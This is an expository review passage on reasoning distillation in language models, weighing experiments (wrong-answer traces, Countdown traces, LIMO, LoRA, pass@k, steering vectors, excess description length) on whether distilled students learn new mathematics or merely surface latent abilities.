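A trace can end in a wrong answer because of one slip in an otherwise sound solution. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested how much this matters. They had the instruct version of Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem, then took one with a correct answer and one with a wrong one. These were ordinary worked solutions without long exploratory reasoning. For comparison, they asked the same teacher for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with the correct ones in different proportions. The table shows the results for the base model Gemma-2-2B. Its scores after training are the highest it reached at any point.

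| Training solutions | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| None, but four worked examples in the prompt | 17 |
| Human-written | 17 |
| Correct answers | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 19 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12 |
| All completely flawed | 8 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers raised the student's score slightly, but training on completely flawed solutions lowered it. The wrong-answer solutions must have contained much correct mathematics, so the student's improvement is weak evidence that it already knew the mathematics. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, produced most of the same improvement.

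Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the ways to choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if the choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. The teacher counted the three choices that include both algebra and geometry three times, under different descriptions, and got 9, which happens to be the correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model trained on valid traces, whose reasoning was invalid for 31.6 per cent of its correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems.

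The harm from wrong answers seems to depend on what the student can already do. On GSM8K's simple word problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached 59 per cent after training on 594 solutions with wrong answers and 58 per cent after training on the same number with correct answers. On Countdown, the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, the model reached 21 per cent with wrong answers and 38 per cent with correct ones. The students scored zero on Countdown without examples in the prompt. The teacher's mistakes may not hurt a student that already knows the basic arithmetic, but a student needs correct examples to learn a new task.

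Qwen2.5-1.5B gained little on MATH500 and GSM8K. Chandra and colleagues measured the base model at 53 per cent on MATH500. Ren and colleagues measured it at 3.9 per cent with a different prompt. After their distillation it scored 38.0 per cent, still well below the base score that Chandra and colleagues measured.

Training on correct solutions does not always produce a gain either. In the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, training on human-written solutions did no better than putting four examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, and its MATH500 score fell from 84.8 to 70.4. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the problems from their main experiment, with human-written solutions in place of the teacher's traces, and its score fell from 77.8 to 74.8. Many of these solutions skip steps, and may have taught the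 student to do the same.

### Traces from a number game

Ren and colleagues removed more of the mathematics by changing the problems. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,000 Countdown puzzles and trained students on the long traces for eight passes. The puzzles require search but only basic arithmetic, so a student can't learn geometry or probability from these traces. The table compares the Countdown traces with ordinary mathematics traces from the same teacher.

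| Student | MATH500: before | Countdown traces | Mathematics traces | AIME24: before | Countdown traces | Mathematics traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 91.5 | 95.1 | 14.7 | 41.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 12.0 | 26.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 11.0 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.7 | 83.6 | 91.7 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
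| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 | 54.5 | 80.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 16.7 |

Training on Countdown traces raised Qwen3-14B's MATH500 score by 13.7 points, compared with 17.3 points from mathematics traces. For InternLM, the gains were 0.8 and 26.6 points. InternLM could evidently learn from long traces, but only when they contained mathematics. Qwen3-14B must have learnt most of the mathematics needed for MATH500 before distillation, whereas InternLM seems to have learnt some of it, or at least how to apply it, from the traces.

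This is among the most direct tests of elicitation across model families, because both students have starting scores and trained on the same traces, which could not have taught either of them the tested subject. A comparison with the shortened mathematics traces, which keep only the tidy solutions, supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-14B scored 91.5 after training on traces with a search procedure and no mathematics, and 82.4 after training on traces with mathematics and no search. InternLM did better with the mathematics traces, scoring 57.9 compared with 54.5 for the search traces.

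On AIME24, Qwen3-14B gained only about half as much from the Countdown traces as from mathematics traces, and Qwen2.5-14B gained about a quarter as much. Harder problems may require methods these students had not learned, or practice at continuing a search through a long derivation.

The difference between Qwen3-14B and InternLM may not be due to model family. The four students that started above 65 on MATH500 all gained from the Countdown traces, and the two that started below 60 did not. One of those two, Qwen3-1.7B, is from the same family as the student that gained most on AIME24. In this small group, starting strength therefore predicts the result at least as well as family does. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that a student can reuse a general search procedure only if it already has enough knowledge to search through. InternLM was also the only student from outside the teacher's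 family, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included some of the test questions.

Longer output may also explain part of the result. Qwen3-14B's answers on MATH500 grew from about 1,100 tokens to 2,300, so the Countdown traces may have helped partly by making it write out more of its working. But longer answers alone did not help. After training, the four students that gained averaged 2,300 to 3,200 tokens per answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, which did not gain, averaged 7,200.

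Halfway through training, InternLM scored 54.2 and its answers averaged 7,400 tokens. If its finished answers were about 2,500 tokens long, then roughly 16 per cent of all its answers must have run to the limit of 32,768. If it had solved those problems as often as the ones it finished, it would have scored about 65. The score without cut-off answers would probably be lower than that, because students tend to get stuck on harder problems, but the failure to stop may be hiding a real improvement.

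The result does not show where the search procedure came from, even for Qwen3-14B. Gandhi and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-3B already checked its work and backtracked on Countdown before any further training, so the larger and newer Qwen likely did too. If so, the traces made an existing behavior more frequent. Qwen3-14B made four fifths of its MATH500 gain in the first half of a pass through the data, which fits this explanation, but a well-prepared student might learn a new procedure just as fast.

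### A thousand examples or fewer

The idea that a few examples can bring out what a model already knows goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, which holds that training after pretraining mainly teaches a model the format and style for using what it has already learnt. The evidence came from LIMA, a model that learnt to respond well to general requests from a small set of carefully chosen examples.

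In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from conversation to mathematics. They argue that a few good examples are enough if the model acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining and has room to write out long reasoning. They started with tens of millions of problems and used several models to discard the easier ones, which left 817. They took solutions from official sources, human experts, R1 and other models, and selected those with clear organisation and frequent checking.

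Training on these 817 examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5 to 57.1 on AIME24 and from 79.4 to 94.8 on MATH500. Its average over ten tests rose from 49.9 to 72.8, while 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts raised it only to 58.3. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the score also rose from 27.3 to 75.4 on problems from the 2024 Chinese High School Mathematics League, which were in Chinese, unlike any of the training problems.

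Ye and colleagues then trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same examples. They say the two students have the same architecture and number of parameters, but that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on much more and better mathematics and code. Qwen1.5 scored 10.0 on AIME24 and 60.4 on MATH500.

The paper does not report Qwen1.5's starting scores, but the model gained at most 10 points on AIME24, because its starting score can't have been below zero. Qwen2.5 gained 40.6. The gain therefore depended strongly on the starting model, although some of the difference could be a floor effect. On MATH500, Qwen1.5 may have gained or lost points, but it finished 19 points below Qwen2.5's starting score.

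Pretraining is a plausible reason for the difference, but the examples may also have suited the newer model better. The researchers used a Qwen2.5 model to filter the problems, and some of the solutions came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or models trained from it.

The amount of mathematics in pretraining is also, on its own, a poor predictor of how well a student learns from reasoning traces. According to Ye and colleagues, Llama 3's training included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice as many as Llama 2 saw across all subjects. Yet Llama-3.1-8B came last when Yang and colleagues trained five students on 5,000 traces. Training on LIMO's examples also lowered the MATH500 score of the much smaller Phi-4-mini.

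Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, obtained a similar result slightly earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, and it reached 50 per cent on AIME24. The first version used traces from Google's Gemini. A later version, s1.1, used traces from R1 instead, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes.

The researchers also raised the student's AIME24 score from 50 to 57 per cent, or about two more problems, without further training. Whenever the student was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. The distilled student could evidently solve those problems by reasoning for longer, but its ability to do so may itself have come from the traces.

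*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success of 1,000 examples to mean that the reasoning ability was latent in the pretrained model. It is hard to see how so few problems could teach all the mathematics in the AIME, but a small number of traces can contain a lot of text. LIMO's training allowed up to 16,384 tokens per example, so its 817 examples could total up to about 13 million tokens, more than the 8.3 million with which Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama lasting new habits. A single long trace can also show the student dozens of checks and changes of approach.

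The quality of the traces also made a large difference. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 of their problems into five grades by how well they explained and checked their steps. Students trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 and 12 points higher on MATH500 than students trained on the worst. The choice of problems mattered too. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 51.5 on AIME24 when trained on R1's solutions to 500 past AIME problems, clearly ahead of the same model trained on 500 easy problems. The content of the examples should matter less than this if they only elicited an ability the model already had in full, although a clear demonstration might also elicit an ability better than a poor one.

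### Small changes to the weights

Li and colleagues tried to limit what the student could learn by limiting how much its parameters could change. They used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's matrices of parameters, LoRA leaves it fixed and trains only the addition BA:

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns and an addition of rank 64, B and A together contain 640,000 numbers, compared with 25 million in W. The result can change W in at most 64 independent directions.

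The table compares LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning on QwQ's mathematics and programming traces. The averages cover the four mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.7 | 67.5 | 53.1 |
| 7,000 traces, all parameters | 33.3 | 77.5 | 62.7 |
| 7,000 traces, LoRA | 40.0 | 77.5 | 63.6 |
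| 17,000 traces, all parameters | 33.3 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| 17,000 traces, LoRA | 33.3 | 90.0 | 64.4 |

LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning. Its lead with 17,000 traces depends on eight AMC problems, so it does not show that LoRA is better. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that LoRA does much worse than full fine-tuning when a task requires a lot of new knowledge. They infer that the student needed little new knowledge here and mainly learnt how to structure its reasoning.

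This is reasonable but indirect evidence about factual knowledge, because they did not teach the same student new facts by both methods. It is much weaker evidence about procedures. The rule "check each result by a second method" takes only a few words to state, so a small change to the parameters could easily encode it, even if the student had never followed it before.

Li and colleagues say that LoRA updated fewer than 5 per cent of the model's parameters, but 5 per cent of 32 billion is 1.6 billion, about as many as Qwen2.5-1.5B has in total. A stronger test would train only a few thousand added parameters. If that produced the same gain, those parameters could hold little that was new, and most of the procedure would have to come from the student.

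## Whether the starting model could already solve the problems

Experiments with altered traces show only indirectly what a student could do before distillation. Researchers can also test the starting model directly, by giving it hundreds of attempts at each problem or by changing its internal computations to see whether better reasoning appears without training.

### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

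If distillation only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the starting model should catch up with the distilled student once both have enough attempts. Their pass@k curves, which give the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, would then meet as k grows. If distillation lets the student solve problems that the starting model could not, the student's curve should stay higher.

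Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, plotted pass@k curves for DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student and its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The student was clearly ahead at every k. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their starting models only at small k and fell behind when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reinforcement-trained version did. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often, whereas distillation gives it new reasoning patterns from the teacher. Pass@k on AIME24 also rose for Phi-4-mini, which Xu and colleagues distilled on a far larger set of traces.

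A lead at every k is good evidence that the student can reach solutions the starting model hardly ever found, but the starting model may still have found them occasionally. If distillation raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.001 to 0.05, the starting model has a 23 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, and the student is practically certain to. The two models would have nearly equal chances only after several thousand attempts.

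Because a high pass@k can include lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that their models had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six that the researchers could judge on AIME24. It could therefore solve most of these problems without guessing. The checks covered only base and reinforcement-trained models, so they don't show how often the distilled student guessed. Lucky guesses are rarely an issue in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

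The researchers included Llama-3.1-8B in their reinforcement learning comparisons, but their distilled student was a Qwen model. DeepSeek also released an 8B Llama student, so the same comparison could be run in a second model family without new training.

### Traces limited to problems the student could solve

R1's traces could have given DeepSeek's student both better reasoning patterns and new mathematical knowledge. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues compared three models of the same size:

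- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the starting model
- DeepSeek's 1.5B student, trained from it on 800,000 samples from R1
- their own student, trained from it only on problems that it could already solve

To train the third model, the researchers had the starting model attempt each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 256 times, and dropped every problem it never solved. QwQ-32B then wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and they trained the student on up to four of the correct ones. They thought these traces could teach the student how to reason but no new mathematics.

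The restricted training raised accuracy on MATH500 from 60 to 68 per cent. On AIME25, the restricted student also beat the starting model at small k, but the starting model caught up and overtook it as k grew. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead of the starting model throughout. At k = 256, it solved 21 problems (70.0 per cent), while the starting model solved 17 (56.7 per cent). Another 256 attempts at each problem did not raise the starting model's score.

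The curves had the same pattern on the 50 MATH500 problems that the starting model solved least often. Choosing these problems probably favours both students, because some of the starting model's lowest scores were bad luck. The restricted student still lost its lead over the starting model. When Kim and colleagues repeated the restricted training with Qwen2.5-3B, the student's curve also converged with the starting model's.

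They also followed individual MATH500 problems, grouped by how often the starting model had solved them in 256 attempts.

| Starting model's successes | Problems | Change counted | Restricted student | DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 18 | Fell to zero | 7 | 2 |
| 5 to 16 | 34 | Fell below 5 | 10 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues infer that the restricted training made the model better at the easier problems and worse at the hardest. But some of the drops to zero successes would have happened without any training. A model with a 1-in-256 chance of solving a problem has a 37 per cent chance of failing all of the next 256 attempts. If the starting model's successes on the 18 problems were spread evenly from one to four, two or three of the problems would fall to zero when the same model tried again without training. If it had solved each problem just once, six or seven would fall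 to zero.

The loss of seven problems could therefore be mostly noise. The second row is stronger evidence. If the 34 problems were spread evenly between 5 and 16 successes, chance alone would push about three of them below five, but the restricted student lost ten. DeepSeek's student lost none, fewer than an unchanged model would lose by chance, so it must have improved on many of them.

### Whether only new knowledge extends a student's reach

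Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation must introduce new knowledge for a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and that learning reasoning patterns alone raises accuracy without widening the range of problems it can solve. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first, but isn't conclusive for either.

The filter meant to keep out new knowledge removed only about 210 of the 7,500 training problems, because the starting model solved the other 97.2 per cent at least once. Without the filter, the student would have trained on nearly the same traces, and its results would probably have been similar. The contrast with DeepSeek's student must therefore come mainly from other differences between the training sets.

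The restricted student had at most about 29,000 traces from QwQ, all for MATH problems, while DeepSeek's student had 800,000 samples from R1, a stronger teacher, on a much wider range of subjects. The difference in quantity alone could matter a great deal for a model this small. Luo and colleagues' Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces just to exceed its starting score, so the restricted student may have stopped training before it had learnt to use the new procedures on hard problems.

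A trace can also teach new mathematics even when the student could already solve the problem. A student that solves the problem about numbers adding up to 17 with a geometric argument could still learn about Lagrange multipliers from R1's solution. Some problems may have passed the filter only because the student guessed the answer, and the teacher's solutions to those could contain everything the student lacked.

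The experiment also does not identify any fact or method that DeepSeek's student learnt. Kim and colleagues infer the new knowledge from the size of R1's training set and the student's higher pass@k, and they acknowledge that it needs to be measured and controlled more rigorously. A better comparison would use one teacher and two equal-sized sets of traces on equally hard problems, with only one set requiring a theorem the student did not know.

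Lucky guesses can also affect the AIME25 result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23 per cent chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 256 attempts. On average, it would get about seven of the 30 problems right. The starting model does not seem to have guessed this way on the 13 problems it failed, because its second 256 attempts at each solved none of them, and random guessing would have solved about three. But DeepSeek's student leads by only four problems, and a few lucky answers could account for part of that lead.

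Even without guessing, the starting model may have had a small chance of solving those four problems. After 512 failures at a problem, the chance of success per attempt can only be said, with 95 per cent confidence, to be below about 0.006. This bound lies within the range of 0.001 to 0.01 from which Kim and colleagues choose their threshold for a solution within reach.

### A teacher with nothing new to offer

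Another experiment in the same paper is a cleaner test of elicitation, although it is mainly about reinforcement learning. The teacher was a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on the MATH problems. It was much more accurate than the original model, but with 256 attempts at each problem it solved 97.0 per cent of MATH500, against 97.2 per cent for the original.

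Kim and colleagues trained the original model on up to eight of this teacher's correct solutions to each training problem. For comparison, they trained it on the same number of its own correct solutions.

| Model | Training problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Trained on its own correct solutions | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained on the teacher's correct solutions | 80.5 | 74.2 |
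| The teacher | 80.9 | 74.8 |

The student gained 11.6 points on MATH500 from a teacher of the same size and origin that could solve no more of the problems than the student could. Distillation can therefore produce a large gain without any outside knowledge. Traces from QwQ, a far stronger model, produced a gain of eight points, which fits the evidence that a small student often learns more from simpler solutions.

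Training the student on its own correct solutions hardly helped it on new problems, so the teacher's solutions must have differed in some useful way. The teacher's solutions were not noticeably longer, and they did not use words such as "wait" noticeably more often. Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had produced good solutions that the original model could not write. They did not establish this, because the original model may have occasionally written such solutions, among many that reached the right answer by poor reasoning. The gain looks elicited when measured by the problems a model can solve, although training also seems to have taught the model some new ways to solve them.

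### Steering a base model without retraining it

Repeated sampling examines only a model's outputs. Inside the model, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can shift the model towards a certain kind of behaviour without changing its parameters. If a steering vector makes a base model reason like its distilled version, the base model must already have had much of what that reasoning requires.

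Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with four of DeepSeek's students and with QwQ-32B, which learnt to reason by reinforcement learning. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected 430,122 sentences from the reasoning models' traces and sorted them into a small number of categories by the activations they produced. The categories correspond to steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
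2. For each category, they searched for a vector that made the base model more likely to write the sentences that the reasoning model had written. They also found one general vector from randomly chosen traces, to capture features common to all of them, such as writing in the first person.
3. The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model read along. At each point, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to decide which kind of step should come next, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

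The table gives the results on MATH500. The last column is the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that steering closed.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek's student | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek's student | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek's student | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% |
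| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek's student | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

The paper's headline figure of 91 per cent comes from QwQ, which is not a distilled model. Steering closed a little over half the gap for the two larger distilled students and very little of it for the two smaller ones. Across all four students, it recovered 34.7 of 117.6 points, less than a third. Even the comparison between the two 32B models is uncertain, because the same base model scored 59.4 in one row and 63.4 in the other.

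Llama did much better on GSM8K, where steering raised its score from 37.8 to 63.4, more than halfway to the student's 83.4. It may have been able to do the arithmetic in easy word problems but not the mathematics in MATH500. Its low starting score on such simple problems could also be partly due to formatting, which steering might have corrected. GSM8K is uninformative for the larger Qwen models because they already scored above 90.

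Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models already have the necessary reasoning steps and that further training mainly teaches them when to use each one. To test the role of timing, they removed or randomized parts of the method in the QwQ experiment. The general vector alone raised the score from 63.4 to 76.8, which is 13.4 points of the full method's 21-point gain. Choosing the categories at random gave 77.8, and using random category vectors gave 77.2. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from constantly steering the model towards the reasoning model's general style, and using the right step at the right time added about seven points.

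The reasoning model may also have contributed to the solutions. At each steered position, the program tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. With QwQ, steering affected about 12 per cent of the tokens, so a 1,000-token solution would include about 120 such choices. Because these choices depend on the problem, they could convey information about its answer even though, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, the 15 category vectors contain far too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of different problems. Even a choice between two candidates at each of 120 positions could convey up to 120 bits, and an AIME answer takes only about 10.

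The researchers suggest that Llama may have done poorly because the search found bad vectors for it, so its results do not prove that it lacked the reasoning steps. They originally thought that distillation, like reinforcement learning, might mainly teach a model when to use its existing steps. But Kim, Jung and colleagues, who studied where distilled reasoning is stored, cite the 2026 conference version of the same work as evidence that distillation can implant new mechanisms.

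### A backtracking signal in Llama

A narrower experiment suggests how a distilled model can combine old and new components. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in DeepSeek's 8B Llama student and its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The student wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where the student backtracked. The researchers had each model read these solutions. For each model, they averaged the activations in the tenth of its 32 layers over the tokens about 8 to 13 positions before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average over the solutions in general, which gave a direction that may represent whatever leads up to backtracking.

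When the researchers added the direction from the base model to the student's activations, the student wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction from the student itself had about the same effect. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in such a large space would score close to 0. The base model therefore represented something relevant to backtracking before any training on R1's traces.

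But neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation gave an existing representation a new use, which means it taught the model to backtrack in response to a signal it already had. A base model trained on a great deal of text may well recognise when a writer is about to reconsider, without tending to reconsider its own work.

The result also does not fit well with the view that distillation only teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. If Llama could already backtrack, steering it with the right vector should have made it do so. However, the two groups found their vectors in different ways, and a vector optimised for the base model might produce backtracking even though an averaged one did not.

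Ward and colleagues describe the backtracking direction as only one part of the mechanism. It was active in many places where the student did not backtrack, and inactive in some where the student did. Adding random noise to the student's activations also made it write "wait" more often, though much less than adding the direction did. The direction probably represents something more abstract than words such as "wait", because it did not work simply by raising their probability.

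This study covered one student model from one family. Gandhi and colleagues had found that Qwen base models backtrack more readily than Llama ones, so the same direction might produce backtracking in a Qwen model without any distillation.

### How few parameters recover a gain

Li and colleagues had argued that reasoning distillation adds little new knowledge because low-rank fine-tuning works as well as full fine-tuning, but their low-rank updates could still involve more than a billion numbers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* restricts training much further, to a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters.

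Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95 per cent of it. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, and extended to reasoning models.

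A rough calculation shows why this points to elicitation. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 200 bytes, about two sentences of text. That is far too little for a new branch of mathematics, so most of what produced the improvement must already have been in the model. Ten thousand parameters can hold 20 kilobytes, or several pages, which is still little room for facts but plenty for a procedure.

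Part of the gap may come from formatting, as in other comparisons with a model that has only been pretrained, and a few parameters might be enough to correct that. The 10 to 100 parameters recovered at most half of the gap, and typically less.

Comparing two students, such as InternLM2.5-20B and Qwen3-14B, trained on the same reasoning traces could help explain why gains differ between model families. If InternLM needed many more trainable parameters than Qwen to recover the same share of its gain, this would support the idea that training on the traces gave InternLM mathematical knowledge that Qwen already had.

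Steering can also be seen as adding information to the model, in an amount comparable with training tens of thousands of parameters. The vectors that raised Qwen2.5-32B's score did not change its parameters, but each contains about 5,000 numbers, so the 15 category vectors and the general one add about 80,000 numbers in total.

### Measuring information instead of parameters

The number of parameters sets only an upper limit on what a student can absorb, since most of them may change very little. The measure that Donoway and colleagues propose counts the information itself. If a student's first losses on n training examples are ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, and the finished student has an average loss of L on fresh ones, the amount absorbed is

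$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

EDL stands for excess description length. For example, a student's loss might start at 8 bits per example and end at 1. If the loss falls after a single example, the student absorbs 7 bits. If it stays at 8 for 1,000 examples before falling, the student absorbs 7,000 bits and reaches the same final loss.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and finds that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance. The experiments covered several model families and sizes, so the pattern does not depend on one family. Tasks included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model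 already had relevant knowledge.

The measure is also a better basis for judging low-rank fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* predicts when low-rank updates will fall behind full fine-tuning, based on how much information a given number of parameters can absorb. By this reasoning, Li and colleagues' update might have been large enough to hold everything in a few thousand traces, whether or not the student already knew it.

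The measure is harder to apply to long reasoning traces than to short answers. A trace contains thousands of tokens, many of them matters of style, and a student absorbs a lot of information when it adopts an unfamiliar style. The measure would count this information even if the student learnt no mathematics. It could also be positive for a small student whose accuracy fell, because the student may predict the teacher's text better while solving fewer problems. Scoring only the final answers would avoid counting style, but it would also leave out the reasoning that distillation is supposed to transfer.

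### Where students store the style of long reasoning

Kim, Jung and colleagues looked for the style of long reasoning in the parameters by comparing the low-rank updates of students trained on different blends of their teachers. Each update changed a student's matrices in at most 16 directions. The updates from teachers that still reasoned at length shared five to eight of these directions, which accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the update's size (measured by squared values). Updates from teachers that had stopped reasoning at length mostly lacked them. The shift was greatest at the blend where the teacher's long reasoning stopped, but its solutions also shortened most there, so the directions may partly reflect length.

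The table compares removing the shared directions with removing other parts of the update. Each figure is the percentage of hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", that remained, averaged over the Qwen, Llama and OLMo students.

| Part removed | Qwen 1.5B teachers | Qwen3 4B teachers | Llama 8B teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Strongest directions | 28 | 6 | 11 |
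| Random directions within the update | 29 | 4 | 24 |
| Directions outside the shared ones | 68 | 51 | 118 |

The shared directions clearly mattered in all nine combinations of student and teacher pair. But with the Qwen3 teachers, random directions that made up as much of the update worked almost as well. The researchers claim that the shared directions have a special role beyond the update's strongest directions only for the three students of the Qwen 1.5B teachers and for the Qwen student of the Llama teachers.

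In the reverse experiment, the researchers had less success adding the shared part of a long-reasoning student's update to a student trained on brief answers. At double strength, it made all nine students write hesitation words early in their answers, but they hardly ever finished. With the two larger teacher pairs, the share of completed answers fell from between 83 and 89 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The shared directions therefore contain the tendency to hesitate, but not the ability to finish a solution.

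With the same two teacher pairs, removing the shared directions left students that closely resembled the untrained ones. Their accuracy was within 1.3 points of the untrained students', and they tended to get the same problems right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with the untrained students at 0.37 to 0.54, only slightly below the 0.46 to 0.57 between separate runs of the untrained students. The students had evidently kept their original mathematical ability during distillation, but the new style prevented them from using it.

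This is the broadest of the experiments on how distillation changes a student's internal workings, because it covers three student families. However, the students had at most 1B parameters, and long traces had made all of them worse. The experiment therefore locates a style that these students copied, but it cannot show where a student stores an improvement. Repeating the procedure on a student that gained from its traces would show whether the gain remains after the student stops writing hesitations such as "wait".
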